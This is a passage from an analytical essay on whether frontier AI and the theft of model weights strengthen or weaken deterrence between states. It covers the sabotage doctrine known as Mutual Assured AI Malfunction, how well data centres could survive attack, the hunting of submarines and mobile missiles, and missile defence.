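Rivals cannot easily find out for themselves either. An essay from the Modern War Institute describes how American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive traces on filter papers. Even then, some American officials did not want to believe the result. The essay predicts that there will be no equivalent way to detect a breakthrough in AI. A holder could publish test scores, but rivals would still have to guess how much damage the AI could do to their power grids.

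Deterrence also requires reassurance. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's condition that the adversary must believe it will escape punishment if it complies. This condition is difficult to meet for a state that prepares its retaliation by planting code in a rival's grid. Nye notes that it can be hard to tell whether such code is there for spying or sabotage. The rival may think the attack has already begun, and the state that planted the code has no simple way to prove later that it has removed it.

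### Weapons, economic pressure and pathogens

A frontier model might instead support punishment by speeding up weapons research. But a better missile design deters nobody until someone builds the missile, and then the missile is the deterrent, though the model may have made it cheaper or available some years sooner. Relative capability also matters here. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could enable one nuclear power to disarm another. Whether or not that is feasible, the prospect gives states a reason to fear being behind, whereas Fox's absolute weapon was supposed to make such comparisons pointless.

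Economic harm is slower, and the punisher usually shares it. In 2009 the Chinese army urged its government to sell some of China's huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out how much this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. Nye calls this kind of restraint "entanglement". AI could make some economic attacks easier, for example by helping hackers disrupt banks, but a punisher that trades with its victim would still be hurt. A target that knows this will doubt the threat. North Korea has less trade to lose, so such threats would be more believable coming from it.

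Biological threats come closer to nuclear ones in scale, and a pathogen does not have to defeat the enemy's AI, but they are much worse suited to deterrence in other ways. An epidemic takes time to develop, its course is unpredictable, and it could spread back to the state that started it. It also cannot be demonstrated harmlessly. Nye credits fear of retaliation with keeping Hitler from using chemical weapons against Britain and the United States. But poison gas does not spread from person to person, so a state that used it could expect its own cities to be spared unless the enemy retaliated.

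A great power also gains little from stealing a model to develop biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both developed them decades before modern AI existed. AI matters more for people who lack a state laboratory, and they may have no territory or population to threaten in return.

### What an optimist can still argue

Optimists can argue that AI could deter some attacks without being as frightening as the bomb, since Waltz says the threatened punishment need only be in proportion to the attacker's expected gains. A 5 per cent chance of losing 50 deters an attack worth 2, but not one worth 20. The threat of an AI-assisted reply might therefore discourage a minor hacking campaign or another provocation with little to gain. This claim is respectable but much smaller than Waltz's claim about war, and most states could also make such threats without AI. Nye cites the analyst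 Martin Libicki's ladder of responses to a cyberattack, which runs from diplomatic protest through economic and cyber measures to physical and nuclear force.

Optimists have a stronger case for dissuasion by defence. Waltz would not have objected, since he wrote that "dissuasion is what is wanted whether by defence or by deterrence". A state can defend itself without identifying the attacker or revealing a secret weapon. Mosk's results suggest that frontier models can make well-run firms harder to attack. They are also an argument for wider spread, because the Chinese and Russian firms without access fell behind. With the model, those firms could repair their software too, which would make attacks on them less promising.

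This kind of safety still depends on keeping up with the attackers' models. Nye expects good defences to stop most unsophisticated attackers, but thinks at least some attacks by a major power's intelligence services will get through. Good software security may also protect an army's communications in war, but it will not by itself discourage an enemy from invading with tanks.

Equal AI capabilities might not keep the peace, because evenly matched states can still hope to win. Waltz says that in 1914 Germany and France believed their forces to be quite evenly matched, and both still hoped for victory. Equality in AI would be even harder to judge. Two states might run the same model weights with very different amounts of compute, and neither could see how well the other's officers used the model's answers. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty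 about rivals' AI capabilities would invite miscalculation. She thinks faster and more open progress could help by giving states a shared understanding of the risks.

Deterrence by punishment might still work if future systems can threaten greater damage. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #84*, report that some experts called October 2026 "Black October" after a run of serious flaws and break-ins, and that people have begun to fear AI-assisted attacks that take down large parts of the internet. If a model could reliably shut off a country's electricity and payments for months, the loss would be so great that even a small chance of retaliation would deter most attacks.

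This would support Waltz only if a state could still do the damage to a defender with an equal or better model. If only the leading state's model could get through other states' defences, only the leader would have a deterrent, and the others would have good reason to fear it. The Modern War Institute essay considers a "wonder weapon" that overrides an enemy's cyber defences and disables its command systems. Such a weapon would let its owner win wars, but it would not make two rivals cautious towards each other.

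The possible gains would also grow. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a critique of proposals to deter dangerous AI projects, observes that the gains from superintelligence are hard to estimate. A state that expected a lasting advantage over all others might value it far more than any piece of territory. A 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 50, which outweighs the gain from an attack worth 20 but not from one worth 60.

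## Whether AI capacity can survive attack, and deterrence by sabotage

Sagan's second requirement for stable deterrence is that both sides have forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. A state cannot retaliate with AI if its rival disables the AI first. Whether frontier AI could meet this requirement depends on the survival of two very different targets, the weights and the compute that runs them.

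### What an attacker can find and destroy

Model weights are almost impossible to destroy. A government can make a hundred copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 for little more than the price of the portable drives. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each copy, matching the 90 per cent of Soviet missiles in Cuba that Tactical Air Command could promise to destroy. If finding one copy doesn't help the attacker find the others, the chance of finding all hundred is about 1 in 38,000.

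Data centres are much easier to find. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (the electrical capacity serving the computing hardware). The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts and the computing performance of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. These figures are approximate and change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts on 6 November, and about a fifth of such estimates are off by more than a factor of 1.4. But the sites' locations are not in doubt. Epoch AI finds them from satellite pictures and building permits, and often infers their power from the cooling equipment. An intelligence service can presumably do at least as well.

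The five largest sites have 28 per cent of the power of all 99. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites on its list in September held an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, so the top five probably hold about an eighth. An attacker that destroyed all five would leave most of the world's AI compute intact, but the biggest surviving site would have at most about half the compute of Colossus 2. Since the record for a single site has doubled every seven months, the attack would set back the largest training runs by at least six and a half months.

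Companies choose data centre sites for power and network connections, and many new data centres cluster around the same infrastructure in the American Midwest and South. The air force also put savings first when it crowded the bases of Strategic Air Command (SAC). A company has even less reason than SAC to pay for survival, because it isn't responsible for retaliating. China has less to lose at any one site, judging by Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI estimates has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

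### What a state can do with the compute that is left

The developer in the earlier example can run 100,000 copies of its model and needs three months to train the next one. Suppose that after an attack its government devotes all the surviving compute either to running copies or to training.

| Compute that survives | Copies it can run | Enough for a hacking campaign that needs 500? | Time to train the next model |
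|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | Yes | 3 months |
| Half | 50,000 | Yes | 6 months |
| A tenth | 10,000 | Yes | 2½ years |
| A hundredth | 1,000 | Yes | 25 years |

Losing nine tenths of its compute would cripple the state's training and most of its economic use of AI, but it would still have twenty times the compute its hackers need. The difference is probably larger than the table shows. Copies of a model can run at unconnected sites, but the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, so surviving chips scattered across sites would train even more slowly than these figures suggest.

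A government that lost the leading laboratories' main sites might also be able to replace them by taking over chips that other firms were using. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI also thinks most AI compute is probably outside the leading laboratories.

A hidden reserve is feasible if it only has to run models. Five hundred copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 need at least 14,000 chips. These would draw 10 to 20 megawatts if they used about as much power as Colossus 2 for the same performance, and Epoch AI says data centres under 100 megawatts are harder to find. The state could announce that the reserve exists without saying where it is, much as Waltz's minor power might deploy dummy warheads. So a state can have something like a second-strike force, though one limited to the lesser kinds of harm that hacking can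 do.

Protecting the capacity to train is far harder. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as one on the surface and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling it would be difficult, expanding it later would be nearly impossible, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. The delay alone might defeat the purpose. If compute at the largest single site kept doubling every seven months, a bunker that opened three years late would have about a thirtieth as much as the largest site above ground.

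Dispersal is more promising in the long run. A reader commenting on Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, points out that if training becomes three times as efficient every year, a run that costs a billion dollars today will cost about $4 million in five years. A government could then carry it out on "dark compute" that no rival knew about. But the largest runs at that time would presumably still need large sites.

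### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is meant to work

Since attacks hurt training most, a rival might use them to stop a state's next model rather than to take away its current one. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state's bid for lasting dominance through superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would trigger sabotage by rivals. The most likely route to superintelligence, according to the paper, is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces the next generation of AI. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human speed. If this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. A rival would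 have reason to fear either outcome, because the developer could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the result, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control.

The rival then works its way up a ladder:

1. It spies on the developer's messages, staff and buildings.
2. It sabotages the project covertly, for example by corrupting training data, making chips fail more often or stealing the weights.
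3. It attacks openly by computer, deleting code or disabling cooling systems and power plants.
4. It attacks data centres or their power plants physically.
5. It widens the conflict to many data centres, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They expect the arrangement to be stable because no state can now protect a project this large, so any government that starts one must assume that a rival will disable it before it is finished. They think states need only a shared understanding of their position, not a treaty. But they also want governments to make the escalation ladder explicit, build data centres far from cities, let rivals inspect them and agree not to harden them against attack. They cite as a precedent the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences to keep themselves vulnerable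 to each other.

MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction (MAD) mostly in name. Peace under MAD depends on a state's weapons surviving an attack so that it can retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on a rival's project being vulnerable to attack before it is complete. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", which made a first strike pointless. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM is a form of pre-emption, like American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program, so critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation.

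That answers the objection that the analogy is bad, but it raises a bigger problem. Sabotaging a rival's research looks more like preventive attack than pre-emption, though Hendrycks and Khoja would say that a rival on the verge of superintelligence is an imminent threat. Even so, states under MAIM would try to keep the peace by threatening the kind of attack that Sagan's first requirement rules out.

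The threat also works differently from punishment. It tells a government that its project will fail, which makes it closer to dissuasion by defence. Suppose finishing the project is worth *V*, attempting it costs *C*, and sabotage stops it with probability *s*. A government that weighs costs will still try if

(1 − *s*) × *V* > *C*

If the prize is worth twice the cost, a 50 per cent chance of sabotage is enough to deter the government. If it is worth twenty times the cost, the chance has to reach 95 per cent. Sabotage seems urgent because superintelligence is assumed to be an enormous prize, but that assumption also makes the threat of sabotage a poor deterrent. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, in a RAND critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. A government might therefore go ahead and see whether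 the attack comes. The threat deters more if the cost includes the risk of a wider war, but then fear of war, rather than of sabotage, deters the government.

### Seeing the project and choosing when to act

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips and data centres are visible but may be poor measures of progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because better algorithms had reduced the need for more hardware. A rival might also mistake a large chip purchase for a bid for dominance when the buyer only wanted to expand its cloud services.

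If real bids are rare, even a good intelligence service can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a rival has a 2 per cent chance of making a bid in a given year. The service detects 90 per cent of real bids and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of years without one. About one alarm in six would then be real, and a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking an ordinary AI program.

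Inspections could reduce the errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might check a site without revealing its secrets. They think states can use the threat of sabotage to demand such access. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs the access to know when its threat applies. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to most of these worries by saying that the race to superintelligence creates the problems, which would exist without MAIM. They are right that ignorance would be dangerous anyway, but bad information does more harm under a policy under which governments act on it.

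Even a rival that can see everything has to decide what justifies an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence through many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. MIRI adds that fully automated research is a very late point at which to draw the line. It would prefer limits on chip manufacture or on how much compute anyone may concentrate in one place. Outsiders could monitor these limits, but the limits would also delay some of AI's benefits.

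Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasters expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. The point about ambiguity is fair, but the comparison favors MAIM, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a laboratory might hand over the last of its research to AI without anyone outside knowing. People inside the laboratory might also disagree about when this happened.

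### Attacks that fail, and attacks that start a war

MIRI expects sabotage to delay projects without stopping them, because developers watch training closely and can go back to a version saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's author had seen, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, but neither side ever halted the other's progress. A few games are limited evidence, but data-centre figures also suggest that attacks would not stop AI development. If an attacker destroyed every site on Epoch AI's list, around half of the world's AI compute might remain. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of such targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

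Hendrycks and Khoja say that laboratories are still badly protected and that rivals could also block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. More importantly, they say MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A government that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection, and one that continues despite repeated warnings reveals its intentions. This argument makes MAIM easier to defend, but it is weaker than the original claim that states must expect their projects to be disabled. A delay helps only if the saboteur can use the time to catch up or negotiate.

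The victim of sabotage may also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotage was riskier than American dominance. Physical strikes would be even riskier. Delaney observes that the United States apparently could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead until it landed.

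Defenders answer that the escalation ladder gives both sides time to stop. A small attack shows that the rival is serious, and negotiations can follow before anyone fires a missile. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that norms can change, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But attacks on the lower rungs are meant to be both covert and a warning, and these aims conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert attacks partly because training runs are so unpredictable that sabotage can pass for an ordinary fault. A developer that mistakes it for one receives no warning, and a developer that correctly suspects sabotage may blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the saboteur. That is true of slowing a project down, but negotiating with the saboteur requires knowing who it is.

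Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that China will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and if that happens, 60 per cent likely that the United States will back down. Together these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three will happen. The estimates are personal judgments, and a reader who commented on them put the chance of low-level sabotage at 60 per cent and of extreme sabotage at 17 per cent. The gap between the reader's two figures seems more informative than either figure alone, because intelligence services already do things similar to hacking a rival's laboratory, whereas bombing one would go well beyond their usual work.

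### The case for making AI harder to destroy

Two RAND proposals aim to make AI capacity able to survive attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while each hides, disperses and defends its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, call for an AI industry that can ride out an attack and for defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Both draw on the Cold War lesson that a country confident it can survive an attack has less reason to strike first.

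Whether protecting data centres is safer than MAIM depends on how suddenly superintelligence could arrive. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country would ever be far enough ahead to dominate. If he is right, protecting data centres would reassure everyone. But if recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into permanent superiority, hardened data centres would protect the country seeking that superiority, and its rivals might feel they had to attack before the hardening was finished. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that what leaders believe about this matters more than which view is right.

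A state could perhaps give both sides what they most need by keeping a small protected reserve for running models and leaving its largest training sites exposed. It could still run models after an attack, and its rivals could still threaten to sabotage the training of its next one. The compromise would last only while training a dangerous model took far more compute than the reserve had. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after a little over four years a reserve with a hundredth of the compute behind one of today's training runs could train an equally capable model in the same amount of time.

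### What stolen copies do to the threat

Theft can make sabotage less necessary. A comment defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing weights is a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between rivals. Delaney thinks China may refrain from sabotage if it is confident that theft would make it competitive again, though its shortage of compute could leave it behind even with the same models. Conversely, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of both disrupting its rivals and stealing their best models.

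But sabotage aimed at a developer can threaten its future models without affecting a copy that has already been stolen. Deleting the developer's weights leaves the stolen copy intact, and the thief can run it on a compute reserve too small to find.

More holders may also mean more projects to stop. If sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each project, and the chances are independent, the probability of stopping all of them is 73 per cent for three projects and 53 per cent for six. Not every thief would have to be stopped, because a recursion needs compute. If each of the 10,000 researchers in Hendrycks and colleagues' example were a model the size of Kimi K3 with its own group of chips, they would need some 240 megawatts, which is hard to hide. If one group of chips could serve ten researchers, 24 megawatts might be enough. Experiments and training would add to both figures, but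 a modest gain in efficiency could still let a project move from a closely watched site to an undiscovered one.

MAIM also conflicts with its proponents' goal of keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want laboratories to adopt the highest level of security, because rivals need to be able to monitor and disrupt them. A network open enough for Chinese intelligence to do this may also be open to thieves. And a company that finds an intruder in its systems may be unable to tell whether the intruder came to monitor the project, sabotage it or steal the model.

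## Whether nuclear deterrence holds as AI spreads

The United States and China lead in frontier AI, and both have nuclear weapons, so the optimist's argument may not require AI itself to deter anyone. If each country can still destroy the other's cities after absorbing a first strike, Waltz's argument applies to them as before, whichever has the better models.

### Why a lead in AI might not bring conquest

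The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that nuclear weapons would still deter a country made stronger by AI. His main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now an invader would risk losing cities, and the thousands of extra warheads in the American arsenal don't change that. AI might make a country much richer and its army much better, but the United States already has both advantages over North Korea and still cannot safely overthrow its government.

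Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state with much better AI might win the early battles and still back down because its opponent has more at stake.

If Fearon is right, the theft of a frontier model matters less for great-power war. A nuclear state that fell behind in AI would not need to fear invasion, so it would have less reason to steal its rival's models or to sabotage them, as it would under MAIM. But in this argument nuclear weapons alone keep the peace, so it implies only that the spread of AI among nuclear powers does little harm. Waltz made the stronger claim that the spread of nuclear weapons does good.

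### Why a disarming strike is so hard

An attacker could escape retaliation by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons on the ground and at sea, or by stopping the ones that survive. Fearon thinks AI, even superintelligence, is unlikely to make either approach reliable. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, lorry-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and many of them depend on sensors, missiles and people rather than on analysis.

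This is demanding. In the earlier calculation, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation was about enough to deter an attacker that stood to lose a hundred times what it could gain. Suppose the victim has 100 launchers and the attacker's chance of destroying each one is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
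| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

The attacker can tolerate a failure rate of about one in 10,000. To demonstrate a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence, it would need roughly 30,000 successful trials in a row, but it cannot hold even one realistic rehearsal. Failures would not really be independent, because a breakthrough in detection might expose every launcher at once, but one mistaken assumption might also ruin the whole attack. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the simulations, but however intelligent the AI is, nobody could tell whether the improved forecasts were accurate or badly misleading.

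The victim can also make itself harder to predict. If a general picks a route by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the result before the order goes out. Decoys add more uncertainty. Here Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be impossible for any computer. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, alongside the former White House official Nikita Lalwani, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment agreed that the problem is very hard but wasn't sure he would go as far as Geist.

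Fearon has no answer for how nuclear deterrence would survive an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he suspects the country would then have bigger problems than nuclear weapons. He thinks this kind of speculation has no rules, because one can always imagine a power that beats every defence. His objection is reasonable, but it limits his conclusion to AI whose powers we can roughly describe.

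It also matters whether an attacker would strike only if it expected to destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy describes a long-running split among nuclear strategists on this question. Most academics hold, as Waltz did, that a strike is pointless if even a tenth of the enemy's weapons survive. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that accepts this second view could be tempted to strike first even if its AI were far from perfect, especially if it already expected a nuclear war. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will go first.

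### Submarines

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI might create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide. At present, missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the search area is vast, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. The field would make a century's progress by 2040. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service. One possible way to detect submarines is magnetic sensing, since a steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field.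 Superconductors can detect very small disturbances but need extreme cold. AI might help researchers find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

Specialists who have studied the known technologies are much less worried. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, acoustics and AI, and found that only the combination of AI and passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, improves detection. He expects those gains to be gradual and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years. He argues that new sensors and underwater drones will do more to protect submarines than to hunt them, because a navy can install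 and maintain equipment more easily near its own coast than near an enemy's.

The two sides disagree more about how fast research will advance than about sonar. If research ran ten times faster, Stefanick's twenty years of progress would take two. But Pruet and colleagues use the tenfold increase as an illustration, not a forecast, to argue that AI's effect on science should be measured. A navy would also have to build the new sensors, deploy them at sea and keep them working despite a rival's interference. Sanchez and Stefanick are more convincing about the next decade, unless AI speeds up construction as much as discovery.

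Geography makes some submarines safer than others. According to Stefanick, American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, while Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect and stay near home, where ships, aircraft and mines can protect them. The main threat to the Russian and Chinese submarines is American attack submarines. The United States had 96 of these in 1985 but only 50 in 2022, and in a war it would also need them for many other tasks.

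China is also trying to make its nearby seas more transparent. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes a planned network of seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, with an AI system called the "Deep Blue Brain" to combine their data. Much of the network is still at the research stage, and Horowitz thinks a fully transparent ocean is unlikely because communicating underwater is difficult. It could still endanger American attack submarines around Taiwan, which would change the odds in a conventional war long before the network threatened missile submarines in the mid-Atlantic.

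Cold War history suggests that a state can spend years with a weaker nuclear deterrent than it supposes. Winter-Levy cites research showing that the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, because the submarines were noisy, they had to pass through narrow waters, and the Soviet navy was slow to adapt. Even so, the Americans never came close to being able to destroy them all.

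### Mobile missiles and command systems

Russia and China also put missiles on large vehicles that move between hiding places. AI is better suited to finding these vehicles than to finding submarines, because American satellites and aircraft collect more images than human analysts can examine. After finding a launcher, the attacker must still hit it before it moves too far. If the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was spotted, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Pimpale points out that a missile fired from a nearby submarine on a flattened path could arrive in ten minutes, which would cut the area to about 140 square kilometres. The attacker would do better still if it could watch the launcher continuously and redirect the missile in flight.

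Simple precautions make this much harder. MacDonald argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that other scholars underestimate mobile missiles because they implicitly assume that armies will operate them badly. Armies can hang netting over roads, build decoy vehicles, and move at night or under cloud. None of these precautions requires advanced AI, so even a state far behind the frontier could take them.

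Sagan, however, would expect at least some armies to operate their missiles badly. In his example, missile crews built every site to the same pattern, which allowed photo-interpreters to identify them, and AI is good at finding such patterns. MacDonald and Fearon show that a state can protect its weapons, but Waltz and Sagan have long disagreed about whether states will do so in time. The Soviet navy's slowness supports Sagan's view.

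An attacker might instead block the order to fire the weapons. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way AI could help with this, and also the most uncertain. The American system for nuclear warning and command has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command posts. Frontier models have become much better at finding software flaws, and a state that stole such a model could use it against a network like this.

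A successful intrusion would probably only delay retaliation. Fearon notes that an attacker who disabled communications would still have to destroy the weapons before the victim restored contact. He also expects states to disconnect their nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly. Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed. The attacker would again struggle to test its malicious code, because trying it on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear attack. Pimpale, who is more worried about deterrence than Fearon, also thinks attackers are unlikely to take over warning systems outright, but expects they could confuse or delay them.

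### Missile defence and the cost of weapons

A country with a perfect missile shield wouldn't need to find every enemy weapon. But such a shield is hard to build because incoming missiles travel at around twenty times the speed of sound and can release decoys that cost less than the interceptors sent to stop them. Fearon adds that a state facing a perfect shield could smuggle nuclear devices into its rival's cities or deliver them by underwater drone. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. These methods would preserve deterrence, but the world would not obviously be safer if rivals hid bombs in each other's ports.

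Pimpale makes the most detailed case that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. He argues that the barriers to a disarming strike are mostly financial, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by doing most of the engineering and paperwork. The country leading in AI could then afford radar satellites that look for submarines' wakes, swarms of underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. In his example, defence is hopeless when a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, but it would become cheap if the price of an interceptor fell to $100,000.

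That fall is a hundredfold, though. A tenfold fall would make an interceptor as expensive as a missile, and decoys would still give the missile an advantage. Even the tenfold estimate looks ambitious. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale uses, research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall only two- or threefold, and to reach tenfold the companies would still have to cut production costs by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale anticipates this objection, arguing that much of the price of components is also engineering work. That is true of some components, such as the instruments that satellites use to find their orientation. His scenario is possible, but it requires several large savings at once.

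Pimpale's argument also depends on a wide gap between the two countries' AI. If the weaker country had similar models, it could make missiles and decoys more cheaply and find the flaws in its own command network. So if Pimpale is right about the danger, the spread of frontier AI to a nuclear rival, even by theft, might help keep the peace. This is one of the better arguments for optimism about the spread of AI. But a country that stole a model and was short of compute and factories would gain only part of the benefit, and it might also use the model to hunt the leader's submarines.

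### What leaders believe

Mueller's point that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, right or wrong, also applies to nuclear forces. A government that wrongly believes its rival will soon be able to avoid retaliation may attack while it still can. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise warns that the mere impression that an adversary can locate nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence.

Such impressions will be hard to correct. Rivals can see a country filling the sea with sensors or building thousands of interceptors, and they have time to respond. But Winter-Levy points out that a country could use AI to get much more out of intelligence it already collects, and no one outside would see a change. Its rivals might miss a real breakthrough or fear one that hadn't happened. The theft of a model could add to the confusion, because the victim would know how capable the model was but not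 what the thief had found with it.

Frightened states would probably act before they were sure of the threat. They might build more warheads, drive their launchers faster, or let junior commanders fire if they lost contact with the capital. Winter-Levy expects such measures to protect second-strike forces but also to increase hostility and cause more accidents.

Fear may also affect how states use AI themselves. Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike force, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. A confident state can take time to check a warning, so it gains little from a system that reacts faster but less reliably. A state that expects to lose its weapons within minutes has more reason to automate its warning system or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed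 vehicles. Horowitz therefore thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan will be more tempted to take such steps than the United States, whose stated policy keeps a person involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons.

The reasoning is persuasive, but Horowitz acknowledges that there is little evidence yet. Russia fits this reasoning poorly because it has shown the most interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons despite having a large and varied nuclear arsenal. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's conventional forces being weaker than those of the United States. If he is right, insecurity in general may matter as much as doubts about the second strike. He also expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people overrate a new technology and stop checking it for mistakes. A country that boasts now about using AI to find its rival's missiles could push that rival into automating during this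 period.

### Where nuclear deterrence gives little protection

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon does not claim that his argument applies to them. He expects AI to make armies better at taking territory from non-nuclear states, and perhaps also marginal territory from nuclear ones, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. The United States could threaten to escalate, but in Fearon's auction it would have to care enough about Taiwan to outbid China. He guesses that once several states have advanced AI, it will favour defenders, because attacking troops have to cross open ground. But a defender that gets the technology late might be conquered before it can benefit.

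Small arsenals are less secure than large ones. If a country had ten launchers instead of 100, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one would destroy them all 90 per cent of the time, and missile defences might stop a strike from a lone survivor. Winter-Levy mentions American missile defence plans that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and still block only an arsenal the size of North Korea's. North Korea, which best illustrates Fearon's argument, is therefore also among the countries with the least margin of safety if AI makes tracking and interception cheaper. Its cheapest remedies would be decoys and more warheads, and building more warheads would be further nuclear proliferation.

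A secure arsenal also does not prevent harm short of war. Mueller thinks that limited or ambiguous attacks below some threshold carry little risk of nuclear retaliation, and that even the victim may not know in advance where that threshold lies. A government is unlikely to risk its cities over a stolen model or a week of computer failures in its hospitals. A rival with a stolen model could therefore do a good deal of damage with little risk of nuclear retaliation.

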